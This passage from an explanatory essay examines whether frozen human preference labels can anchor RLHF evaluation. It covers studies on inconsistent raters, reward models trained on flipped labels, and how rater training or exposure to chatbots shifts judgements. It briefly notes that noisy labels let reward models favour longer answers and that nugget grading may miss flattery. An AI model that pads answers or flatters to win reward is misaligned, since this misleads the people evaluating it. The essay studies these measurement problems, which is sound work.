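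However, Dietz's experts see AI answers before they write their criteria, though they don't see AI suggestions until afterward. Dietz shows them answers because people find it difficult to list everything that matters from scratch. If every system leaves out the same important fact, the expert may not think of it either. The prototype also previews which answers would satisfy a nugget, so that the expert can fix a badly worded one early. This could tempt the expert to soften a demanding criterion until current systems meet it, much as two developers in *Who Validates the Validators?* relaxed their rule about proper nouns. Dietz reports no experiment comparing the method with others. One simple test would be to have half the experts write their criteria from the source documents alone, then compare the two groups' criteria.

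Nuggets are better for judging an answer's content than its tone, and would probably miss most flattery. The AI that matches nuggets to answers can also change without notice, so it needs its own anchor set.

### Whether there is a preference to freeze

A frozen label is useful only if it recorded a real judgement. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels did not, drawing on two old findings about surveys. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. People also make up preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call these constructed preferences, and they can change with the wording or order of the questions.

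The researchers looked for both in two public datasets. In one, a person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another person rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In the other dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

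Some of these contradictions may have innocent causes. For example, a rating of "Hi there!" may depend on which other greetings the rater has just seen. But the more consistent half of the annotators also rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. If a company had used the original majority labels as fixed anchors, almost one in five would have depended on which annotators it included.

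This doesn't establish that the filtered labels are better. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 can't contradict herself much, which may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't yet know whether filtering improves reward models.

Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold their preferences in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty participants chose the better of two chatbot answers in 20 comparisons. After four of these comparisons, the next page showed each participant the answer they had rejected, presented it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object in 91% of these cases. One participant rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised its accuracy when it was presented as their choice.

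People may have missed the swap because the page showed only one answer and they trusted it. Some of their justifications described the answer they had actually chosen. People can also have a preference and still fail to notice a swap a minute later.

### Bad labels and good accuracy

Wu also measured how unreliable labels affect a reward model by reversing some of Anthropic's early preference labels before training. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy on unaltered test labels by only 0.9 percentage points. The average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers fell much faster, halving when about 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

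The Bradley-Terry formula explains why the two measures come apart. Take a pair of answers that raters would split 70 to 30, and reverse a share of the votes at random:

| Votes reversed | Votes for the better answer | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The better answer keeps its majority until half the votes are reversed, so a well-fitted model still gives it the higher reward, but by a shrinking margin. Engineers could compensate by weakening the RLHF penalty if every margin shrank by the same proportion. In Wu's models, however, longer answers gained an advantage. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed.

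The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart almost destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the easiest 30% left it largely intact. This is worrying because people are probably least consistent on close pairs. Wu found that engineers can detect even 10% corruption if they train several models or have a reference they know is clean. An anchor set could be that reference only if its own labels are correct.

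### Noisy preferences can still be real

The most direct reply to the objection is that an unsteady preference is still a preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their first choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. People who pick their favourite 80% of the time would be expected to match their earlier choices at this rate, since two such picks match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves accept that training on this kind of weak preference can be reasonable.

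Stronger preferences seemed more stable. Participants favoured the same answer again 74% of the time when they had called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", though ten people are too few to be sure of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that preferences are probably stable where one answer is clearly better.

An anchor set doesn't require each rater to be consistent, because random changes mostly cancel out over 200 anchors, but a shift that many raters share won't cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions might cause such a shift. If stress makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the warmer answer, and a fifth of the votes come from stressed raters, the warmer answer's overall share rises by 3 points however many votes the company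 collects. Their numbers are illustrative, and they have no data on whether this shift happens.

If people construct preferences from what is in front of them, the company also has to show the anchors on the same page with the same question each time. Otherwise, it may mistake the effect of a redesign for a change in its raters. It could keep only items that the same people judge the same way weeks apart, but most of these would be easy cases. Few would be questions of taste or politics, where a model's influence seems most likely.

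### Instructions are influence too

Companies could instead try to stabilise judgements by training raters more thoroughly. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) shows how much training can change judgements. Participants compared two routes taken by a delivery van in a simple computer game, where the van lost a point for each move, earned points for coins and earned 50 for reaching the goal. A person can judge a route by the points the van collected or by how close its moves came to the best possible ones. A route that picks up a coin while leading away from the goal may be better by the first standard and worse by the second.

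In one experiment, the researchers displayed one of these two measures next to each route. They didn't tell participants to use it, but participants' choices moved towards it. In another, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the measures, and their choices moved towards it. When participants then switched to a new game, only training in the simpler measure, counting points, still had a clear effect. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" also moved choices slightly towards counting points, although there were only nine people per group.

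The researchers reply that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not what people valued. That is a fair description of their game, because they had taught everyone how many points each event was worth. Nobody has such a list for chatbot answers. If a rater has no settled view on whether a good answer should be brief or thorough, an instruction to favour brief ones gives her a preference instead of helping her express one.

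This kind of influence is at least visible. A company can date its instructions, publish them and compare raters who received different versions, whereas a rater who picks up a preference from a model's outputs may not know it. But training can also spoil an anchor set. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, testing organisations commonly mix expert-scored answers into markers' work, and may retrain or dismiss markers who disagree with the experts too often. This gives markers a reason to match the old scores, so continued agreement no longer shows that their standards have stayed the same. A marker may also be retrained for finding a real flaw in an answer the experts approved.

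### Keeping a standard or correcting it

Fixed labels protect only against model influence that comes after they are made. If the people who made them had already absorbed a model's habits, or had approved its suggestions, the labels still contain that influence. They also reflect whatever preferences their makers chose to include, as does the reference data that companies mix into training.

Fixed reference labels also become outdated. Li notes that if the proper standard for an answer changes, the test will still show a disagreement between the judge and the anchors, but the judge may be right. Correcting the scores can then do harm. For example, raters might learn to notice missing caveats, so that the average score for a set of old answers without caveats falls from 80 to 70. A new chatbot that always includes the caveat scores 85, as it would have under the old standard. A company that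 treats the ten-point fall as drift and adds it back will report the new chatbot's score as 95, which is ten points too high.

Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time. If a company replaces a quarter of them each year, three quarters remain to link one year's scores to the next, but errors accumulate across the links. If each yearly link has an independent standard error of 1 point, the standard error of a ten-year comparison is about 3.2 points (the square root of 10). Never replacing any anchors avoids this, but after ten years the company is still comparing its chatbot with the original answers, judged by the original standard.

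Whoever relabels the anchors has probably read chatbot output since they were first labelled, so relabelling can introduce the influence that the anchors were meant to detect. As a precaution, the company can keep the old labels and ask for a reason whenever a new one differs. Another person can check for a missing caveat or an invented figure, so the company can accept a change made for either reason as a correction. If the only reason is that the answer now seems badly written, the rater may have developed better taste or grown used to the company's chatbot, and the company can't tell which from the labels alone.
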